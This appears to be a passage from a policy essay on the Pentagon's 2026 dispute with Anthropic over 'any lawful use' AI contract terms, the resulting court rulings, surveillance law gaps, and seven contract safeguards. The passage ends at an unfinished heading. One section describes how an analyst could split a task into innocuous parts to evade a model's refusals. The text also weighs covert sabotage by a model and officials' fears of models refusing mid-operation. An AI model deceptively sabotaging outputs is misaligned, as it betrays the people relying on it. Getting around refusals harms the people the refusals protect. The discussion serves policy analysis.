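The Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The official announcements gave few details. The Intercept then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) explains that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses included logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes later became the basis for the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

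All four contracts also gave the companies an advisory role, with information flowing in both directions. The companies were to forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", in the contract language The Intercept quotes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the claim behind this service dubious. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

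The contract language on the prototypes is more general than Goodfriend's description, and it doesn't establish what any tool has done. But it does make ignorance a weaker excuse, because a company that helps an intelligence customer design its tools knows what they are for, even if it never sees any prompts.

### How the negotiations failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had thought well of its developer, Anthropic. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared the company to support top secret work. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force throughout, and nobody in the department had treated them as a security risk.

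In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email.

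On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the term. If the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.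 The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

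The formal decision that followed was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, but gave no legal basis for stopping an aircraft manufacturer, for example, from using Claude in its accounts department. By then, more than a hundred business customers alarmed by the broader announcement had contacted Anthropic, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue during 2026.

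### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It announced that it had kept limits similar to Anthropic's, including a ban on mass domestic surveillance. But the extracts it published include the term Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". The promises about surveillance in those extracts mostly refer to laws that already bound the department. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the wording allows any use the government considers legal.

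After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the wording in early March. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further agreement, and that the contract held the department to surveillance law as it then stood, even if Congress later weakened it. If the full contract confirms this, OpenAI obtained much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not apply to messages from Americans that an agency collects while monitoring foreigners, and it does not protect the foreigners themselves.

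OpenAI relies on technical limits as well as contractual ones. It provides the models through its own cloud service and says it keeps control of their safety systems. According to a document found by The Intercept, however, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for national security "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it.

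The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. OpenAI may well be right about the draft, but the corresponding passage in the version signed on 27 February is completely redacted, so outsiders can't check what replaced it. The Intercept is not neutral either, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for.

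In May the Pentagon signed further agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, attributes Anthropic's absence to the dispute over safety restrictions. The Pentagon lost a product its secretary admired when Anthropic refused its terms, but the military still had AI from other companies.

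### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had assigned them to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
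| What the person might do | Sabotage, malicious insertion or other subversion | The same kinds of act, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company fits the term "any person" much more easily than "an adversary". But the courts also interpreted the same events differently.

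Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

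Almost all the evidence about sabotage supported Anthropic. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or read what users type. The department and its cloud suppliers test each model before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Michael's conduct also fitted poorly with his memorandum. Two days after describing an unacceptable threat in it, he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

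The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of "financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The court took a similar view in its final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

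The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract during that time. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI, and the negotiations continued. The department acted only after Anthropic finally rejected a term the department considered essential. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the speech, had caused the designation.

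The timing also fits Lin's reading, because Amodei's public statement was both his final contractual refusal and the criticism. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, since it listed the company's behaviour in the press as a separate reason. It makes Lin's conclusion about motive more convincing, at least for the sweeping measures announced on social media. Katsas is more convincing about the ordinary decision to stop buying from a supplier that rejects an essential term.

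Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not cover the case, and she did not decide the question of speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk Congress meant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her about the statute and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements described different threats.

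Henderson's reading seems more natural. The law lists sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which all work by deceiving the customer, but Anthropic had put its limits in the contract. The majority's best reply is that the words "otherwise manipulate" are broad, and that a model's trained refusals can disrupt an operation even if the supplier has announced them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases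 since 2018.

For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling, which remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, blocks the ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties.

The government has not consistently avoided Anthropic. In April the company offered agencies access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for defensive work. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was among the first to use it.

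### The government's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not an unelected executive like Amodei, should decide how the country fights. Voters elect the president, who appoints the Defense Secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts. Hegseth wanted "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In this view, the law already forbids improper surveillance, and a supplier that adds its own rules puts its judgment above the legislature's.

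Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic probably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer could reasonably take this to mean having to phone a supplier during a battle. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the appeals court's majority still thought the episode had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

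The most practical part of the case is the uncertainty about how a model will behave. The appeals court majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom, and nobody can predict every judgment it will make. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court.

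The majority also thought that somebody has to weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of failure, and wrote that "in our Republic" this task belongs to the president and the secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

This is a serious argument for democratic control, and a company that could secretly disable weapons would be intolerable, but the argument is less convincing as a defence of the blacklisting. The worry about refusals concerns how Anthropic trains its models, whereas the negotiations were about contract terms that the company could not enforce technically. The main example of a refusal in Lin's order came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon could also have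 protected itself fully by choosing another supplier.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to any particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. He defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that the limit on weapons was a warning about the product, because Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human.

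Anthropic's limit on surveillance was a response to gaps in the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written for it. Much of American privacy law assumes that it takes people and time to make sense of scattered records. If a model can combine a person's movements, purchases and contacts in seconds, a fairly harmless practice can become dangerous while remaining lawful. Anthropic also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended.

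In its opening brief to the appeals court, quoted by MLex, the company argued that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems" and found no malicious code or hidden access. It said he had merely disagreed with its refusal to remove "two narrow contractual restrictions".

The word "narrow" helps Anthropic legally, but it also reflects how limited the company's objections were. Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Its objection to autonomous weapons concerned what the technology could do at the time, and its objection to surveillance covered only Americans. The company risked billions in lost sales by taking this position, though a reputation for principle may attract other customers and staff.

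### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to both

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. But in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), it objects to a system in which people's exposure to surveillance depends on "closed-door contract negotiations" between military officials and an AI company. It blames Congress for not passing privacy laws that would make such negotiations unnecessary, and doubts that Anthropic or any other company would always refuse to allow surveillance.

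The changes since 2024 support the EFF's position. Google dropped its pledge after less than seven years, and no customer or citizen had a vote on the decision. A competitor may accept what one company refuses, as OpenAI did within hours, even if it later negotiated better wording. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, and would stay in force when a company changed its policy.

The courts have given companies only limited help. The EFF notes that Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism but left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are themselves protected speech. If they are not, a company that quietly refuses a surveillance contract may have less protection than one that publicly objects to it.

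### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" term protects people only as far as the law does, and the customer's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so a court may not review their lawyers' interpretation for years. American and British law leave some particularly large gaps in protection.

Purchased data is the largest legal gap for Americans. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a telephone company. Agencies have maintained that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy, and phone apps and advertisers sell a great deal of it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data on people in the United States, and searched the US portion without a warrant. The NSA acknowledged in a letter released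 in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet connections, though not the content of their messages. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence had warned in a report released in 2023 that purchased data now includes sensitive facts about nearly everyone.

In 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework directing agencies to take extra care when buying the most sensitive commercial data. The agencies apply it themselves, and it does not require a warrant. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful tool that it could use to surveil Americans. With purchased data, a model can take a phone that is kept overnight at one address and carried to a mosque or a union office, match it to a name in another database, and write a summary.

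This gap may have decided the negotiations. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published in March 2026, Amodei wrote that near the end the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. He said the phrase described exactly the use that worried the company most. He later apologised for the memo's angry tone. The memo gives only his side, but it fits the company's other arguments and suggests that both sides knew what the word "lawful" would allow.

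Limiting a model to "lawful" uses rules out very little surveillance of foreigners abroad, because the main American surveillance laws protect US persons. An agency could have a model translate a foreign trade union's intercepted messages, work out who organises its strikes and list their names. The agency would have to apply its internal rules and President Biden's 2022 order, but no court would have to approve the names. OpenAI's bar on domestic surveillance would not apply and, on its face, neither would Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Which company won the contract would therefore have made little difference to someone in the position of the exiles whom Condor hunted.

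British law has gaps of another kind. The intelligence agencies must follow the Investigatory Powers Act, under which judges review the most intrusive warrants. But several general laws that restrain other public bodies apply to the agencies weakly or not at all:

- Data protection: a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers the agencies. It gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone, but an agency can set this right aside when national security requires it. A minister's certificate counts as conclusive evidence that it does.
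- Discrimination: the Equality Act 2010 leaves the agencies out of its list of public authorities that must consider how their policies affect different groups. The police are on the list, and campaigners have used the duty to challenge facial recognition.
- Bulk datasets: since 2024 the agencies have been able to keep and examine collections of personal data under a lighter procedure if people have "low or no" expectation of privacy in them. The government wanted this partly so that the agencies could train AI.

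Some of these exemptions have good reasons, since an intelligence agency cannot tell a suspected bomber which automated system flagged him. But they weaken the promise in an "any lawful use" term, because a use that would be unlawful for a police force can be lawful for an intelligence agency. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

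### What Washington has proposed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not appear to fill these gaps. The steps the White House has announced to implement it are internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for companies' internal controls. These steps apply to AI developers and do not restrict what a government customer does with AI. Auditors might notice that a company was breaking its own usage policy, but they could not inspect an intelligence agency's prompts on a classified network.

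The three main bills on advanced AI before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers concern a model's capabilities, and a model that passes such tests can still be very good at sorting people into lists.

Other proposals deal with surveillance directly. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never voted on it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to write limits like Anthropic's into law, including a ban on the Pentagon's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Her bill would answer the EFF's complaint that privacy depends on private contracts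 and the Pentagon's complaint that companies make the rules. Foreigners would still be protected only by internal rules and company policies. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

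## Which contract terms and policies the historical record supports

Until Congress legislates, the limits on how American intelligence agencies use commercial AI will come mostly from contracts, through companies' terms and government purchasing rules. Seven safeguards are worth testing against the historical record: a ban on named uses, protection for foreigners as well as citizens, limits on transfer to partner intelligence services, logs open to an outside inspector, refusals built into the model, a right to suspend service, and publication of the terms.

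### Existing guidance for suppliers

The usual starting point is the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under them, a company should find out how its products might harm people, act on what it finds, check whether that worked, and report publicly if the risks are severe. It should start early, because the structure of a contract can raise or lower the risk. The responsibility covers all internationally recognised human rights wherever the company operates, so a victim's nationality makes no difference.

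If a customer is doing the harm, the right response depends partly on the company's leverage, meaning its power to change the customer's behaviour. The company should use any leverage it has and, if it has none, try to gain some, for example by acting with others. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing whether that would itself hurt people. The commentary on the Principles also gives the usual legal test for aiding a crime, which is knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime.

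In September 2020 the American government turned these principles into advice for companies that sell surveillance products to foreign governments. The US State Department (2020) called the advice voluntary and urged companies to consider staying out of a sale if the customer would "likely misuse" the product. It covers products that can monitor people even if their makers never intended this, and data analytics is one of its examples, so it probably extends to language models. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) sets out the practical steps:

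- Before the sale, study the record of the particular agency, its country's surveillance laws, and the chance that somebody else will end up using the product. One warning sign is a law that requires data sharing with governments that abuse human rights.
- In the contract, limit the uses, restrict who may analyse and share the data, and keep the right to end service if the supplier alone concludes that there is misuse.
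- In the product, remove dangerous functions and prefer cloud access to installation on the customer's premises.
- After the sale, review the customer at each renewal and after political changes, investigate complaints, and publish a report at least once a year.

A company that followed this list would not have sold Eagle to Gaddafi's intelligence chief. But the guidance applies only to sales abroad, so it would not cover a model that an American company sells to an American agency, even if the agency uses it on behalf of a foreign service.

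ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute in Washington, objected to a draft, arguing that many companies cannot judge whether a foreign agency will abuse a product. It wanted the State Department to help them more. The objection is fair for a small manufacturer, but less so for a company with a $200 million defence contract.

Newer guidance on AI mostly does not cover intelligence work. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the Guiding Principles to governments that buy AI. It criticises the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention, and notes that the EU's AI Act lets companies export systems banned in the EU.

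### An invented request

Suppose an American foreign intelligence agency runs a commercial language model on its classified network. An allied regime's security service sends the agency the phone records of three million people, showing who called whom, when and from where, along with the membership rolls of trade unions, student groups and a legal opposition party. The service asks the agency to merge the files and rank the 5,000 most influential "subversives". Two recent bombings in the regime's capital killed 40 people, and the service promises to treat everyone on the list lawfully.

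The work is ordinary. An analyst could have the model match names to phone numbers, write a program that scores people by their contacts, and draft a paragraph on each of the top 5,000. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes all the components: maps of activists' networks, risk scores based partly on social connections, and blacklists that governments share. Harrison and Wisniak acknowledge that some of their examples are hypothetical.

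American law would do little to prevent this, because the people are foreigners abroad and the Leahy laws do not cover intelligence sharing. Even President Biden's 2022 order on sharing intercepts may not apply, because the ally collected the data itself. The agency's decision would depend on its internal rules, its officers and any terms its contract with the supplier adds.

### A ban on named uses

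On a classified network the supplier usually cannot see what analysts do, so a contractual ban works only if the customer's staff obey it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that such a ban is weak because the government acts first on its own interpretation of the terms, and the company can only dispute that interpretation afterwards, in a process that may take months or years.

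Clear wording helps, as it did when Congress banned military aid to Chile and Uruguay by name. Microsoft's written rule against mass surveillance of civilians gave it grounds to act against an Israeli unit in 2025. But Polaroid's distributor ignored a clear ban, and NSO's customers hacked journalists after promising to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime.

The bans in the known Pentagon terms would not cover the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also limits high-stakes automated decisions, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives "social credit" systems as an example. But the contract wording only stops the model from taking over decisions that existing rules reserve for a human, so an officer could satisfy it by signing off the 5,000 names.

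A better ban would forbid using the model to select people for surveillance, detention or attack because of their politics, religion, union membership or descent. An ally could try to evade this by resubmitting its request as a search for "terrorist suspects", so the ban should depend on the data used, not the label. A party's membership roll, for example, shows only who belongs to the party. The ban would need an exception for groups that carry out attacks, and regimes would try to stretch it, much as Saudi Arabia stretched the definition of terrorism to include promoting atheism.

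### Protection for foreigners

A company cannot forbid the surveillance of foreigners and still serve an agency that collects foreign intelligence, but it can apply the ban on selecting targets for their politics to everyone. This might be easier to follow on a classified network than the present rules, because analysts would not need to establish a person's citizenship first.

The record supports extending surveillance protections to foreigners more consistently than any other safeguard. In 1973 the NSA took Americans off its watch list, and nobody asked about the 6,000 foreigners on it. The agency's later agreement with Israel's Unit 8200 protected Americans and citizens of the other Five Eyes countries but not Palestinians. Germany's Constitutional Court has since required the country's foreign intelligence service to respect the basic rights of people abroad, and the service still operates.

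A rule meant to protect foreigners might not protect them, because legal protection can fail even for citizens, as it did when the Bush administration had the NSA bypass the FISA court after 2001. Agencies would probably break such a rule more readily than one protecting citizens, because foreigners have fewer lawyers and no votes.

Without this safeguard, the analyst handling the request would delete any Americans from the list and send the rest. No published Pentagon AI contract includes the safeguard.

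### Limits on onward transfer

Intelligence agencies already mark documents with the countries that may receive them, and a classified network could attach a similar mark to anything a model produces. A contract could then bar the agency from giving a partner a list of people compiled with the model unless a senior official had first assessed in writing how the partner was likely to use it. The limit should cover tools as well as lists. Otherwise the agency could withhold a list of 5,000 names but send the ranking program, which the partner could rerun every month.

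The best precedent is Canada, whose defence department and armed forces decided under the 2019 Act to withhold information because they could not reduce the risk. Conditions that are supposed to work after a transfer have failed. The Canadian police put a caveat on their last fax about Maher Arar, and the United States still deported him. Libya gave assurances about Sami al-Saadi and then tortured him. The official should therefore give an ally's promise little weight if its police have a record of torture.

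OpenAI's published account of its agreement does not mention partner services, and no other published AI contract limits transfers to them. A limit would also have to apply to every company involved. Tillipman notes that when a contractor builds a model into its own platform, a separate agreement between that contractor and the developer may govern how the military uses the model.

### Logs open to an outside inspector

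A system on a classified network can record who gave the model a task, what files they attached, what purpose they stated and what the model produced. The difficulty is finding an independent reviewer who is allowed to see those records, and the best precedent for this comes from banking.

After September 2001, the US Treasury began to search international payment messages for signs of terrorist finance. The company that carried the messages later moved part of its data to Europe, so the United States needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement, and a stricter one took effect in August 2010. Overseers appointed by the company and the European Commission now monitor the Treasury's searches. An analyst must enter the search's connection to terrorism before the system will run it, and the overseers can demand more justification or block the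 search.

According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022), the overseers checked all 29,807 searches made between December 2018 and November 2021. They queried 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260, as too broad. They finished every check within one working day, and the Treasury passed on no results before the check was done. The program still answered all 508 requests from European authorities in that period, so the checks did not stop it from working.

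The low number of blocked searches may reflect careful analysts or lenient overseers. The Commission's team examined only 20 searches in detail and found no breach. Scale is a bigger problem, because the overseers dealt with about 40 searches per working day, whereas thousands of officials might use a language model many times a day. Inspectors would have to concentrate on tasks that produce names, and software could flag those tasks.

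The NSA is a counterexample, because it destroyed its early watch-list reports before the Church Committee could see them. An inspector therefore needs a copy that the agency cannot delete. The agency could also cite the third-party rule to argue that no outsider may read the files in the invented request, because they belong to an ally. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected this argument, but an American contract would have to settle it explicitly.

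OpenAI says that its cleared staff and automatic classifiers can verify that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the Pentagon as a customer. Biddle found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but the government had blacked out all of it. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government has not yet produced their contracts for classified networks.

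Under a rule like the Treasury's, an inspector would see the 5,000 names before the ally did, whereas with ordinary yearly inspections, the arrests might happen before an inspector saw the names.

### Refusals built into the model

A refusal trained into a model works wherever the model is deployed, even on a network the supplier cannot see, and it can take effect before anyone has made a list. For this reason, Tillipman thinks technical controls may achieve what contract terms cannot.

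People who refused to do the work were often the last safeguard. Rabbi Elia Barzilai refused to draw up a new list of Athens's Jews, and William Austin defended the confidentiality of the American census. A model that ranks 5,000 people in an afternoon removes most of the clerks and analysts who might have objected, and the model's refusal can partly make up for their absence. But governments often found replacements. The Phoenix Program continued when American advisers transferred out, and Unit 8200 continued without its 43 protesting reservists. An agency can replace a model that refuses more easily than trained staff.

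The analyst could also split the request into parts, such as matching names to phone numbers, finding the best-connected people in a network and sorting a table. Police do all of these when they investigate fraud. A model may detect the purpose if the request puts the word "subversives" beside a union's membership roll, but it has little chance if it is given only two tables of numbers.

The model should refuse openly, and the customer should know in advance roughly which requests it will refuse. A model that appeared to help but deliberately returned a bad ranking would commit the sabotage that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of threatening, and the ally's police would arrest the wrong people.

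American purchasing policy has opposed letting AI models refuse tasks. In his January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical limits too. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, published *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft contract clause that would have barred models from refusing to produce an analysis because of their supplier's "discretionary policies". Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the agency dropped this provision in June, together with a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". So civilian purchasing policy has moved away from the Pentagon's position, at least in draft.

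### A right to suspend service

Whether a supplier can shut off a system depends on where the system runs. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli unit's cloud services, but neither Amesys nor Anthropic could switch off what it had already delivered. OpenAI supplies its model to the Pentagon only through the cloud, runs the safety controls itself, and says it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms.

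The legal right may be weaker than it looks. Tillipman explains that under a standard federal contract, a company in a dispute normally has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's AI deals seem to be more flexible agreements that give the company only the rights it negotiated. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) notes more broadly that a supplier's leverage depends on the purchasing route. Tillipman also cites a *Washington Post* report that officials would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement.

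Suspension also comes late. NSO ended its contract with Dubai's ruler only after his agents had hacked Princess Haya's phone, and Unit 8200 moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. In the invented request, the ally would probably have its 5,000 names before the supplier knew about them. Suspension could still prevent next month's list, which matters because repression usually depends on new names.

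The Pentagon reasonably fears losing a tool in the middle of an operation. Microsoft disabled particular services for one unit and left the rest running, which suggests a compromise. A contract could allow similarly narrow suspensions, with notice, but exempt systems that soldiers depend on for their immediate safety.

### Publication of terms

An agency can keep its uses of a model secret and still let the supplier publish the limits on those uses. A useful publication would include the full wording of the limits, who inspects the logs, and how many times the supplier has suspended a customer.

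Both SHAMROCK and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement support publishing contract terms. Because the assurances given to the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK were private, nobody outside the companies and the government could test them for almost 30 years. OpenAI released extracts from its agreement, and after critics examined them, it negotiated stronger wording within days. But The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither the company nor the government would release the contract itself.

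Published promises can also mislead. NSO's human rights policy did not prevent the later Pegasus attack on Omar Radi's phone. Publishing a policy is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody can check whether the policy is followed. Publication would not stop the invented request, but an analyst who disliked the request could cite a public rule, and journalists and members of Congress would know what to ask about.

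### Comparing the seven

| Safeguard | Who has to make it work | Earliest point at which it could stop the 5,000 names | Nearest existing term or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named uses | The agency's staff and lawyers | Before the analyst starts | OpenAI's contract, for other uses |
| Protection for foreigners | The agency's staff and lawyers | Before the analyst starts | UN Guiding Principles |
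| Limits on onward transfer | A senior official at the agency | Before the list leaves the agency | 2020 State Department guidance on data sharing |
| Logs open to an outside inspector | The inspector, with the agency's cooperation | Before the list leaves, if the agency has to wait | The agreement on bank data |
| Refusals built into the model | The supplier | When the analyst gives the model the task | OpenAI's safety controls |
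| Right to suspend service | The supplier | After somebody discovers the list | OpenAI's contract |
| Publication of terms | Both parties | Only indirectly | OpenAI's published extracts |

The historical record most strongly supports combining a ban on selecting people as targets because of their politics, which should also protect foreigners, with a requirement that an outside inspector check any list of names before it goes to a partner. The ban gives the inspector a definite rule to enforce, and enforcement makes it harder to ignore. Refusals by the AI model are a useful addition because they work without anyone's cooperation, but an analyst can get around them too easily for a company to rely on them.

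A supplier can ask for all three terms but cannot carry them out alone, because the government has to admit the inspector and stop its own officers from sending the list. These terms would therefore work best as standard requirements that the buyer sets for every supplier. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* similarly proposes that governments turn their legal and policy aims into technical and contractual requirements when they buy military AI.

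### Whether companies should decide

The democratic objection is that private companies should not limit what an elected government may lawfully do. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares an AI company that sets conditions with an aircraft manufacturer that sells the military a fighter and then decides which missions it may fly. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, report that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, drew much the same lesson from the dispute with Anthropic. People who like Anthropic's limits might dislike another company's. Rozenshtein imagines a future supplier that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

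But Rozenshtein also defends a company's right to choose its customers and terms if it accepts losing the business. Such terms are not a veto, because the government can decline them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* adds that purchasing powers are not meant to force a company to accept terms it has rejected.

The democratic argument is also weaker for secret work with foreign partners. No voter in either country would hear about the 5,000 names, and the people on the list cannot vote in the country whose agency ranked them. In 1948 the Defense Secretary's representative, who did not want an open debate, dropped a bill that would have helped legalise SHAMROCK.

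Still, the objection shows that company rules are not enough. Like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the limits. Until it does, a company's terms are a reasonable stopgap.

### Whether another supplier would take the contract

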